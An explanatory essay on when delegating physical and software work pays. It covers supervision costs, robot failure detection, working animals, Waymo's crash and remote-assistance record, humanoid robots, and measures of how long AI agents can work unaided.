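A robot that sometimes fails can still save work, because a person can step in and fix the problem. How much it saves depends on how often people have to step in, how long each fix takes, and how much damage the robot does before they arrive.

### The cost condition

Delegating a task to a machine pays when

*M* + *S* + *F* < *H*

All four terms are costs for the same amount of work:

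- *M* is the machine cost. It covers the purchase, installation, energy and repairs, spread over all the work the machine does in its lifetime.
- *S* is supervision, meaning the wages of the people who watch, help and reset the machine, for the time they spend on it.
- *F* is the expected cost of failures, which is the number of failures times the average damage each one does. Damage includes broken goods, delays and injuries. The time people spend putting things right belongs in *S*.
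- *H* is the cost of having a person do the task.

For decades, the cost of computing alone made mobile robots uneconomical. Moravec estimated that a robot's computer could at best replace a driver, whose work was worth perhaps $10 an hour, while an hour on a supercomputer cost at least $500. Computing is now so much cheaper that the costs of supervision and failures can determine whether delegating work to a robot is worthwhile.

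Suppose a robot makes 100 actions an hour, as many as a person would, and a supervisor takes three minutes to fix each failure. The robot costs $5 an hour, and the worker it replaces and the supervisor each cost $20 an hour. At 99% success, the robot fails once an hour, which costs $1 of the supervisor's time. At 95%, it fails five times an hour, which costs $5.

| Success rate | Machine | Supervision | Hourly total if a failure does $1 of damage | Hourly total if a failure does $10 of damage |
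|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $5 | $1 | $7 | $16 |
| 95% | $5 | $5 | $15 | $60 |

Both versions of the robot cost less than the $20 worker if failures do little damage. If each failure does $10 of damage, the 95% robot costs three times as much as the worker. So the same robot could save money when sorting laundry but lose money when unpacking glasses.

Rescuing a robot can also take longer than doing the job by hand. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded shirts on unfamiliar arms in 80% of attempts. At that rate it would fail on six shirts out of 30, and six rescues at three minutes each would take 18 minutes. Someone who folds a shirt in half a minute would finish all 30 in 15 minutes.

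### How many robots one person can look after

In the example, one person can look after at most 20 robots at 99% success, since each needs three minutes of help an hour. At 95%, each needs 15 minutes, so the limit is four. Researchers call this limit the fan-out and calculate it by dividing the average time between interventions by the time each intervention takes.

*FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality system for controlling drones, calculates the fan-out from measured times. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and the formula gave a fleet of about ten, which implies around 26 seconds per intervention. Some of these interventions would have been needed even if no drone had failed, because pilots also had to launch drones after charging and reroute them to spread out the inspection work.

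Long jobs need much higher reliability at each step than short ones. If a job has 50 steps and the robot succeeds at each one 99% of the time, it finishes without help in about 60% of attempts (0.99⁵⁰). At 95% per step, it finishes in only 8%. These figures assume that steps fail independently and that the robot can't recover. Recovery would raise them, but they would fall if one step left things in a state that made a later step impossible. Agia (2026) warns in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that steps that work well separately may fail in sequence for this reason.

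### Why the average misleads

A person with 20 robots at 99% success would have 60 minutes of repairs to do every hour. The person can keep up only if the failures come exactly three minutes apart. Real failures sometimes come close together, so some robots have to wait for repair. At other times nothing is broken, and the person can't use the free time to do later repairs early.

In a standard queueing model where failures come at random and repair times vary randomly around three minutes, about three of the 20 robots are out of action at any moment. The average stoppage lasts 11 minutes, even though the person is idle about 16% of the time. With ten robots, the average stoppage falls to about five minutes.

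The queue of robots waiting for help gets longer when the supervisor takes breaks. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) includes breaks in its calculations for a system in which one person demonstrates difficult steps to a fleet of robot arms. A queue is useful in that system because it keeps the person busy, but in a workplace, waiting robots produce nothing. A supervisor who rests for ten minutes an hour can look after at most 16 robots instead of 20.

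The worst case is when many robots fail for the same reason. A change in the lighting, a lost network connection or a faulty software update can stop every robot at once, much as a power cut in San Francisco stranded driverless taxis. If all 20 robots stop together, the last one waits 57 minutes for help to begin. Pooling supervisors lets a large firm even out random failures, but it helps little when the whole fleet stops.

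Researchers have tried to manage the queue in several ways. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), robots learn when to ask the operator for help. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) lists other methods, such as filtering the robots' requests or prioritizing robots by how soon they will stop. These methods make better use of the operator's time but don't speed up individual repairs.

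### Noticing a failure

All of this assumes that someone finds out when a robot fails. If the robot can't detect its own failures, a person has to check its work. At 100 actions an hour, checking each one for ten seconds takes nearly 17 minutes, over five times as long as repairing the one failure expected at 99% success. Late discovery also increases the damage, since the robot keeps working until someone notices.

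Robots become harder to supervise as fleets grow. *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) addresses the problem that people with many robots lose the ability to judge which one most needs their help. It describes software that learns a person's preferences from the choices they make with a few robots, then uses those preferences to pick the robot that needs help in a larger fleet.

Agia's failure detector, Sentinel, combines two methods. The first relies on the fact that the robot, like one running π0.7, plans again before it has finished its last plan. Sentinel measures how much the overlapping plans disagree about the same moments and adds up the disagreements:

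*η* = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₙ

If *η* passes a threshold, Sentinel raises an alarm. Agia set the threshold so that about 95% of a sample of successful runs stayed below it. The alarm catches erratic behaviour, but misses a robot that does the wrong thing without behaving erratically. To catch those failures, the second method shows video of the robot to a vision-language model and asks whether the task is progressing. The model took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is too slow to prevent a collision but fast enough to notice a robot that is stuck.

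Agia tested Sentinel on 20 runs of a real robot pushing a chair, ten of which failed. Its first method caught eight of the failures and its second caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm among the ten successful runs.

Ten runs are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, and even a modest rate would take up much of a supervisor's time. Suppose a detector raised a false alarm on one in ten successful actions. With the 99% robot, the supervisor would get about ten false alarms for every real failure. If each false alarm took a minute to dismiss, one person could supervise only four robots, no more than with the 95% robot and a perfect detector.

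### Moravec's three conditions

Moravec based the three commercial conditions in *Rise of the Robots* on the failures of earlier mobile robots.

**The vehicle must be affordable.** In the 1980s several small companies built robots for transport, floor cleaning and security. The robots often cost over $50,000, and no company sold more than a few dozen in a decade. Moravec thought builders could save money by adapting existing forklifts and floor scrubbers.

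A robot must not need a specialist to install or reroute it. Laying guide wires under a concrete floor cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and fixed the routes. Later robots steered by walls and markers, but experienced programmers had to tune each stretch of the route, and customers couldn't count on getting such a programmer. Jobs such as floor cleaning don't earn enough to pay for this kind of installation.

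Customers wanted more than a month of flawless work from a robot, but they forgave a breakdown after six months. Research robots that found their own way were far from this standard. *Autonomous Free-Ranging Utility Robots for Mass Market before 2005* (Moravec, 1998) reported that in new areas they got lost, got stuck or fell within hours.

These conditions come from Moravec's experience in the business, in which he had a commercial interest. The 1998 document proposed a commercial venture, and in 2003 he helped found Seegrid, which planned a cart that customers could train by pushing it once through a building. He didn't survey buyers, so six months should be treated as a rough indication of their patience.

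A robot that performs 100 actions an hour performs 800 in an eight-hour shift. Six months has about 130 working days, so the robot would perform about 104,000 actions. One failure in that time is a failure rate of roughly one in 100,000, or a success rate of 99.999%.

This is a thousand times stricter than the 99% that allowed one person to look after up to 20 robots. One reason is that a firm with a supervisor on duty can tolerate one three-minute stoppage per robot per hour, whereas Moravec's customers had bought robots to work alone. Some of the failures, such as running over an employee's foot, also did more harm than a short stoppage.

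His condition also allows mistakes that the robot corrects itself, because it applies only to problems that take the robot out of service. If a robot recovers unaided from 99 out of 100 mistakes, it can make one mistake in every 1,000 actions and still meet the standard. Improving recovery may be easier than eliminating the mistakes.

Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, gives a rule of thumb that reaching 99.9% reliability takes at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration, and each further nine takes ten more. By that rule, 99.999% would take at least 30 years. Brooks has experience building several families of commercial robots, but he refers to robots delivering 99.9% "of the time", which isn't quite the same as 99.9% of actions. A robot that recovers well or has remote assistance could also be useful long before it reaches 99.999%.

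### Working animals

People have long used animals as workers, so there is direct evidence of how much work can be delegated to them. The amount varies greatly among horses, dogs and bees.

American farms had more than 24 million draught horses and mules in 1910, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. *Reshaping the Landscape*, a study of how tractors changed American farming, estimates that farm horses and mules ate the output of about 22% of all harvested cropland between 1880 and 1920. In 1915 their feed took about 79 million acres, or roughly three acres per animal. Horses gave farmers much more power and could keep their footing on a rough field, but a person had to guide them along the furrow and couldn't do other work in the meantime.

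Herding dogs do more of the work themselves. *Environmental Factors Associated with Success Rates of Australian Stock Herding Dogs* (Arnott, Early and colleagues, 2014) cites an estimate that 270,000 work in Australia, three or four per livestock producer. In its survey, 812 owners reported that on average 80% of the dogs they acquired became successful workers. The owners volunteered and judged their own dogs. An earlier estimate was that 25% of dogs fail.

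Of 864 herding dogs that owners had dismissed, 54% lacked instinct or natural ability, while only 9% had problems with training. A herding dog already tends to circle and drive animals, and the handler directs this tendency with calls and whistles. *Estimating the economic value of Australian stock herding dogs* (Arnott et al., 2014) puts the return on a dog at 5.2 times its cost. The median dog cost its owner AU$7,763 over its working life and did work worth about AU$40,000.

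**Guide dogs.** Leading a blind person through traffic is further from a dog's natural behaviour and takes longer to train. Harvey, Craigon and colleagues (2017), in *An evidence-based decision assistance model for predicting training outcome*, followed 1,401 dogs in the programme of the British charity Guide Dogs. The dogs lived with volunteers for about a year, entered formal training at 14.4 months on average and qualified at 22 months. Of the 1,401 dogs, 816 (58%) qualified. The charity withdrew 384 for behaviour and 103 for health, and kept 74 for breeding.

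Other programmes have failure rates that are as high or higher. *Predicting guide dog career success using machine learning and large language models* reports that 50% to 70% of candidates for working roles often fail, as do close to 80% of dogs from shelters. An organisation without its own breeding programme rejected 40% of its dogs, according to *Rejections in an non-purpose bred assistance dog population*. These rates are hard to compare because organisations differ in how strictly they choose puppies.

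*A New Metric for Quantifying the Relative Impact of Risk Factors* reports that about 70% of the British charity's qualified dogs work until retirement, typically after eight years. The charity withdraws 14% earlier for health and 16% for behaviour. In a New Zealand study described in *Many Pros and a Little Cons*, owners returned 36% of 118 dogs before retirement age. Even a good guide dog does only part of the work of a journey. The owner decides where to go and gives directions, while the dog deals with kerbs and obstacles. The last stage of training therefore teaches dog and owner to work as a unit, according to *Using the incidence and impact of behavioural conditions in guide dogs*.

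Robot makers can copy a machine that works, whereas dog trainers have to start again with each puppy. But the copies share the original's faults, so they are more likely to fail together.

**Hired bees.** Honeybees come closest to full delegation. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reports in *Cost of Pollination* (2026) that almond growers in the region that includes California rented 1.63 million colonies in 2025 at $209 each, or $340.7 million in all. Fees for other crops were mostly much lower, from about $20 for blueberries in one region to $114 for watermelons in another. Pollinating almonds costs more partly because they flower early, so beekeepers have to bring colonies out of dormancy, according to a USDA report quoted in The Packer's *Bees More Valuable for Pollination Than for Honey*.

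The bees pollinate the almonds while collecting food as they would anywhere. Nobody trains them or steers them between trees. The grower pays for a by-product of their natural behaviour and controls it only by deciding where and when to put the hives. He can't tell the bees to skip a row, or to switch to picking the almonds once they are ripe. The beekeeper also does a good deal of work that no individual bee has to deal with, such as transporting the hive and keeping the colony alive.

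### What animal-level ability would supply

In each of these cases, people either steered the animal or chose work close to what it already did. A machine with the abilities of a bee or a dog would have similar limits unless its builders added something the animal lacks.

A machine with insect-level ability would meet some of the requirements very well. If it learned a new place as quickly as a bee, it wouldn't need a specialist to install or reroute it. If it got lost and searched the way a desert ant does after missing its nest, it would need fewer rescues. Steady footing and a tolerance for changing weather would reduce the number of rescues further.

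Reliability is less certain. A guide dog may work for eight years, but a firm couldn't accept the losses that a bee colony tolerates. Animal-level ability also doesn't guarantee a low price. A robot bee that cost thousands of dollars would have trouble competing with a colony that rents for $209.

A machine doing delegated work also has to recognise when it has failed by its owner's standard, and then stop safely or call for help. Animal-level ability doesn't guarantee this, because an animal notices only failures that matter to it. A foraging bee can tell that a flower has no nectar, but she doesn't check whether she has pollinated it.

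The clearest gap is in understanding instructions. Bees take no instructions from people. Dogs learn a limited set of commands, and a guide dog needs months of training for one kind of job. Neither animal could follow an employer's instruction to "clean the second floor, but leave the desks alone." Current robots are in some ways ahead of animals here, since generalist robot policies accept spoken or written instructions, although they often fail to carry them out.

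A floor-cleaning robot could therefore meet the cost condition without an animal's full range of abilities if it understands which rooms to clean, gets itself out of most corners, and calls a person when it can't.

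## What deployed robots and driverless cars do without help

Robots already do a lot of useful physical work, mostly in places that people have arranged for them. A factory arm stands on a fixed base and picks up parts that arrive in the same position every time, while technicians program and repair it. Warehouse robots drive on flat floors between shelves arranged for them, and people deal with dropped goods and blocked aisles. Self-steering tractors follow satellite-guided lines across fields that the farmer has mapped. Robot vacuum cleaners and pavement delivery robots work in less orderly places, homes and streets that weren't designed for them. But each does one narrow job, and somebody still has to empty the vacuum cleaner, load the delivery robot and free either one when it gets stuck.

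A factory robot can last for years. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, mentions a Sawyer, an upper-body humanoid made by his former company, Rethink Robotics, that worked in an Oregon factory until late 2025. It had run for 35,236 hours, equivalent to about four years of continuous operation. The hour count doesn't measure how often someone had to restart the robot or put a part back within reach.

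Driverless taxis are a better test of machines in open environments because other road users do nothing to make the job easier. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its early rival Cruise, owned by General Motors, suspended service in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. General Motors shut Cruise down a year later.

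### How much Waymo drives, and where

In February 2026 Waymo had 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). By late September it had about 4,000 vehicles and gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

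Waymo's fleet is concentrated in a few cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in Denver and San Antonio. Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) attributes these targets to a Semafor report based on unnamed people familiar with the plans, so they are less reliable than the estimates of the current fleet.

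Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed the data that Waymo files with California's regulator. From July to September, Waymo's cars gave 4.08 million rides in the state and drove 33.3 million miles, 47.9% of them with no passenger on board, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. An empty car has no driver to pay, but it uses energy, wears out and sometimes needs help.

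Waymo chooses the streets its cars drive on but doesn't rebuild them. The cars behind its safety record drove only on urban roads that had already been mapped (Quartz, 2026). Traffic, pedestrians and roadworks still change from hour to hour, so these streets are an open environment in that respect. But because the cars already have a map, they don't need a bee's ability to learn an unknown place in a few minutes.

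### Crashes compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. On its safety data page, Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate for average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes with injuries, 82% fewer than the estimate of about 1,020 for human drivers. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

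Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police records and the miles people drive in each area. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most. It then adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, its cars' injury crash rate would come out about 74% lower than the human rate.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, found in its own comparison that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) counted crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The study used about 50 million Waymo miles from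 2021 to 2024, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

The results for single cities agree much less well:

| City | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's estimate for human drivers | Waymo's advantage in injury crashes | IIHS: advantage in all reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
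| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | None (4% more crashes, small sample) |

The two advantages are for different kinds of crash over different years, so they needn't match. But Waymo's crash rate varies little between these cities, while its estimate of the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The size of the advantage in a given city therefore depends heavily on how well Waymo has estimated the human rate. The overall conclusion that the cars crash less is much better supported, because an independent group reached it with its own method.

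Raw crash counts can make the cars look less safe than they are. Infobae reports 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records, but those records include any contact with a vehicle, person or property. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour.

Critics quoted by Infobae object that the average human driver is an easy standard to beat, since the average includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. This objection matters to a taxi company, which might reasonably ask whether the software drives better than an attentive person in a new car. It matters less to other people on the road, who have to share it with average drivers. Clubic notes that Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths.

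The crash record also reflects the combined performance of the cars and their remote staff. If a remote agent stops a car from making a mistake, the crash figures improve but don't show that a person helped.

### How often the cars need people

Waymo distinguishes remote assistance from driving. When a car can't determine what to do, it sends a question to a remote agent, who looks at the situation and gives advice that the car can accept or reject. Agents don't watch cars continuously. Only the Event Response Team, which is based in the United States and handles crashes and other incidents, could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's remote staff can teleoperate a car, driving it themselves at up to 10 miles per hour.

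About 70 Waymo remote assistance agents were on duty at any moment in February 2026, or one for every 43 vehicles in the fleet. Their shifts add up to about 11,800 hours a week. Waymo provided 400,000 rides a week, so each ride took less than two minutes of an agent's time on average. The cars drove about ten miles per ride, including miles without passengers, and a human driver averaging 20 miles per hour would take half an hour to cover that distance. Remote assistance therefore takes roughly 6% of the labour that driving the cars would take.

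It is harder to find out how often the cars request help. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

Using California data, Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in three months at which remote staff helped a Waymo car, or about one for every 206 miles. There were about four such stops for every 100 rides, so at least 96% of rides had none. If the stops were spread evenly over miles with and without passengers, about 98% of rides would have had none.

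Based on Bloomberg's estimates of fleet sizes in San Francisco and Los Angeles, each car needed help at a stop slightly less than once a day. The cars probably get other help too. California had about 73 of these stops an hour, so 70 agents would have handled about one each per hour, not counting stops in other states. Either the agents also answer many questions that aren't in this count, or Waymo keeps a large reserve of agents for busy periods.

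The rate of stops per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. If that rate holds, Waymo will need more agents as it grows. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty.

Brooks points out that a count of agents leaves out other workers. Waymo pays people around $20 through an app called Honk to fix small problems, such as a door that a passenger left open. Tow-truck operators use the same app to find cars with more serious faults. At the depot, other people clean the cars and plug them in. A human taxi driver does most of these tasks as part of one job, but with driverless cars they have become several separate jobs.

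Waymo says that it "does not rely on remote drivers," while Brooks speaks of a "partial-only autonomy strategy." The two accounts are compatible, because no one steers the cars remotely through traffic, but the service would soon stop without the people who answer questions, shut doors and connect chargers. In judging whether driving can be delegated, the low number of staff minutes per ride matters more than whether the number is zero. Nobody outside Waymo can calculate the same figure for the workers on Honk and at the depots, because that would require knowing their hours as well.

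Half of Waymo's agents work overseas, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office considers this a safety risk, partly because messages take longer to arrive. Waymo says the typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A quarter of a second would matter a great deal to someone steering a car remotely, but much less to someone advising a stopped car.

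Wrong advice is a more serious problem. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave the car incorrect information. This single case doesn't show how often cars follow dangerous advice.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

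A dark traffic light is a routine problem for one car. Drivers are supposed to treat the junction as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then goes in turn. Waymo designed its cars to do this too, but the fleet got into trouble in the following way:

1. A car at a dark signal was sometimes unsure whether it could safely go, and asked an agent to confirm.
2. The car waited for the answer.
3. As the blackout continued into the evening, more cars met more dark signals, and requests arrived faster than agents could answer them.
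4. Waiting cars blocked the junctions, including for other Waymo cars.

During San Francisco's December power outage, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials, using Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, or more than one for every five signals crossed. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the city had only about 1,000, so SFCTA must have counted some more than once.

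People had to retrieve cars in person at least 63 times. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. Emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. So the staff who handled stuck cars were as hard to reach as the agents. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

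Waymo told California's regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances," according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo did not say then how many cars had stalled, but the count of nearly 1,600 came out later at a city hearing.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2025) that the incident was an "operational management failure" and that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. Brooks thinks Waymo had kept a debugging feature from early testing without enough staff to support it. Waymo gives a similar explanation, but describes the check as a precaution from its early deployment that the company had not yet adapted to a larger fleet.

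Waymo responded with an update that tells its cars about power cuts so that they can go ahead "more decisively." Brooks thinks Waymo is solving the problem by removing a safety check. Fewer questions would shorten the queue, but whether the cars would be less safe depends on how often the agents caught real mistakes. If the agents nearly always told the car to go ahead, the check mostly added delay.

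Changing how the cars treat dark signals won't prevent every failure of this kind. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. The power cut also affected mobile phone networks, which both the cars and the Honk workers use. Brooks asks what would happen after an earthquake, when those workers would have to look after themselves first. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 police, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its cars, but they would be busy after an earthquake too.

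Human taxi drivers can also make traffic worse in a blackout, but one overloaded office can't stop them all, because they don't all depend on the same 70 people. The cars' average need for help was about one recorded stop a day, and an average like that gives little warning that a whole fleet will fail at once.

### Flooded roads and freeway roadworks

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept the car away, according to The Washington Times (2026), but no one was hurt.

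Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the same driving system because they shared its fault. It could also restrict them all at once, without sending any to a workshop. On the day of the accident, it used weather rules and changes to the cars' maps to bar the fleet from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still developing a permanent fix.

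The car had detected the water, so better sensors alone wouldn't have saved it. It needed either a rule to stop or the judgement to do so. The temporary fix added neither and instead kept the cars away from roads where they would need one.

Waymo dealt with roadworks in a similar way. In May 2026 it stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars operated around construction sites, according to the Arizona Daily Star. Federal data showed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, so a crash there doesn't seem to have prompted the decision. The cars began gradually returning to freeways at the end of July.

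The pause may have reduced the number of rides. Hubbard found that weekly rides in California fell from about 315,000 in June to about 288,000 in July and August, then rose to about 357,000 in September. The timing fits, but the data can't rule out other causes.

Waymo sensibly withdraws its cars from conditions they can't handle, which helps keep the crash rate low, so the crash rate covers only the places and weather Waymo has accepted. A city that wanted to replace its taxis or ambulances would also need to know how many hours a year the service is unavailable, and those hours are likely to include some when people need it most.

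The fleet seems to be getting more reliable where it operates. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California from July to September, down from 291 in the previous quarter, although it drove 18% more miles. The rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable data. Part of the improvement could come from the freeway pause and the extra empty driving, but collisions per ride also fell by about 29%.

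IIHS warns that the current system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to monitor a much larger fleet. Its researchers had to read and classify the written description of each crash. The abstract of their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as the number of incidents grows. If the fleet reaches 20,000 cars and regulators don't ask for better data, outsiders may know less about its safety than they do now.

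### Humanoid robots

The evidence Brooks reviews includes no comparable record for walking humanoids. Makers can count the robots they have shipped, but a shipped robot may be standing in a laboratory, performing at a trade fair or controlled by a hidden operator. It would be more useful to know how many hours robots work for paying customers, how many items they handle and how often someone steps in.

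Brooks's company Rethink Robotics delivered thousands of its Baxter and Sawyer robots to factories between 2012 and 2018, and many are now in teaching and research laboratories. The delivery figure doesn't show how many did years of factory work like the Sawyer in Oregon. Both models had only an upper body, so they didn't have to balance or walk.

In January 2026 Brooks wrote that today's humanoids had not demonstrated any practical work. Some of his other complaints bear directly on how much they can do without help:

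- Makers' videos show robots handling objects by themselves, but in live demonstrations a person teleoperates them.
- Plans for robots in customers' homes all involve a remote operator.
- A robot that falls over needs a person to get it back up.
- The battery lasts for minutes rather than hours, and the robot can't recharge itself.

If a person remotely operates a robot in a home, that person is still doing the work, so it hasn't been delegated to a machine. This could still be worthwhile if wages are lower where the operator lives, or if the recordings help train a robot that later works alone. But a customer can't tell from a tidy kitchen whether the robot worked alone or a person operated it.

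Walking also creates a safety problem that robots on wheels or fixed bases avoid. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors. When the power was cut on the Baxter and Sawyer robots, a circuit used the motors as brakes so that the arms wouldn't drop onto anyone. A balancing robot that loses power may fall on whoever pressed the button. Makers have started to build lighter robots, which do less harm when they fall, but these can't carry much or support an elderly person getting out of bed.

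Brooks has a stake in this argument, having sold a rival kind of robot and criticised humanoids for years. His claim that they do no practical work is sweeping, and he doesn't support it with a survey of customers. But some humanoid builders were also cautious. Brooks quotes a Wall Street Journal article from December 2025 in which Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, said that the company had been trying to work out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work." Kaan Dogrusoz, chief executive of Weave Robotics, said at an industry event that humanoids were "not yet well defined products." Company leaders normally have reason to promote their products, so these remarks are more convincing than Brooks's list.

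This was the situation at the end of 2025, and the models that control robot arms have improved since then. A humanoid maker that wanted to prove Brooks wrong could publish a figure like the one Waymo has to file in California, using hours of paid work instead of miles and counting every intervention.

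## Work already delegated to software agents

OpenAI has published a figure for how often people step in when its software agents work, which makers of humanoid robots don't do for their machines. A software agent is a program, built on a language model, that works through a task by itself, for example by reading files, writing code and running it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers the tasks that the company's own researchers gave to agents. Over the previous six months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

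Agents have since improved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates that agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 13% in March. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the rate rose from 23% to 46%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

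So a researcher who hands over most of a day's work can expect to have to help the agent or redo the work about two times in three. OpenAI's researchers still delegate a great deal. By mid-August their agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, which is more than many employees earn in a week. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but an outside firm would have to include such sums in the cost condition.

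### Who writes the code

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted.

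These shares were reported by companies that sell the models, and outsiders can't easily check the figures. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. After the deadline, Redwood Research examined the prediction in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and doubted that it had come true even at Anthropic.

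A share of code also differs from a share of work. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People still choose the goals and review the results. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses its own models. Staff with access to the most capable one reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier, and human researchers remained in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

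### METR's time horizons

METR also produces the best-known measure of how much work an agent can take on. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to an agent, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent succeeds half the time, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent can run unattended, and agents usually finish much faster than people do.

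Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists how the horizon has grown:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original 2025 paper, attributes the earlier growth mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes.

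By May 2026, AI models had reached the limit of what METR's test could reliably measure. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it used at the time. In November, METR published results from a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

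The models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

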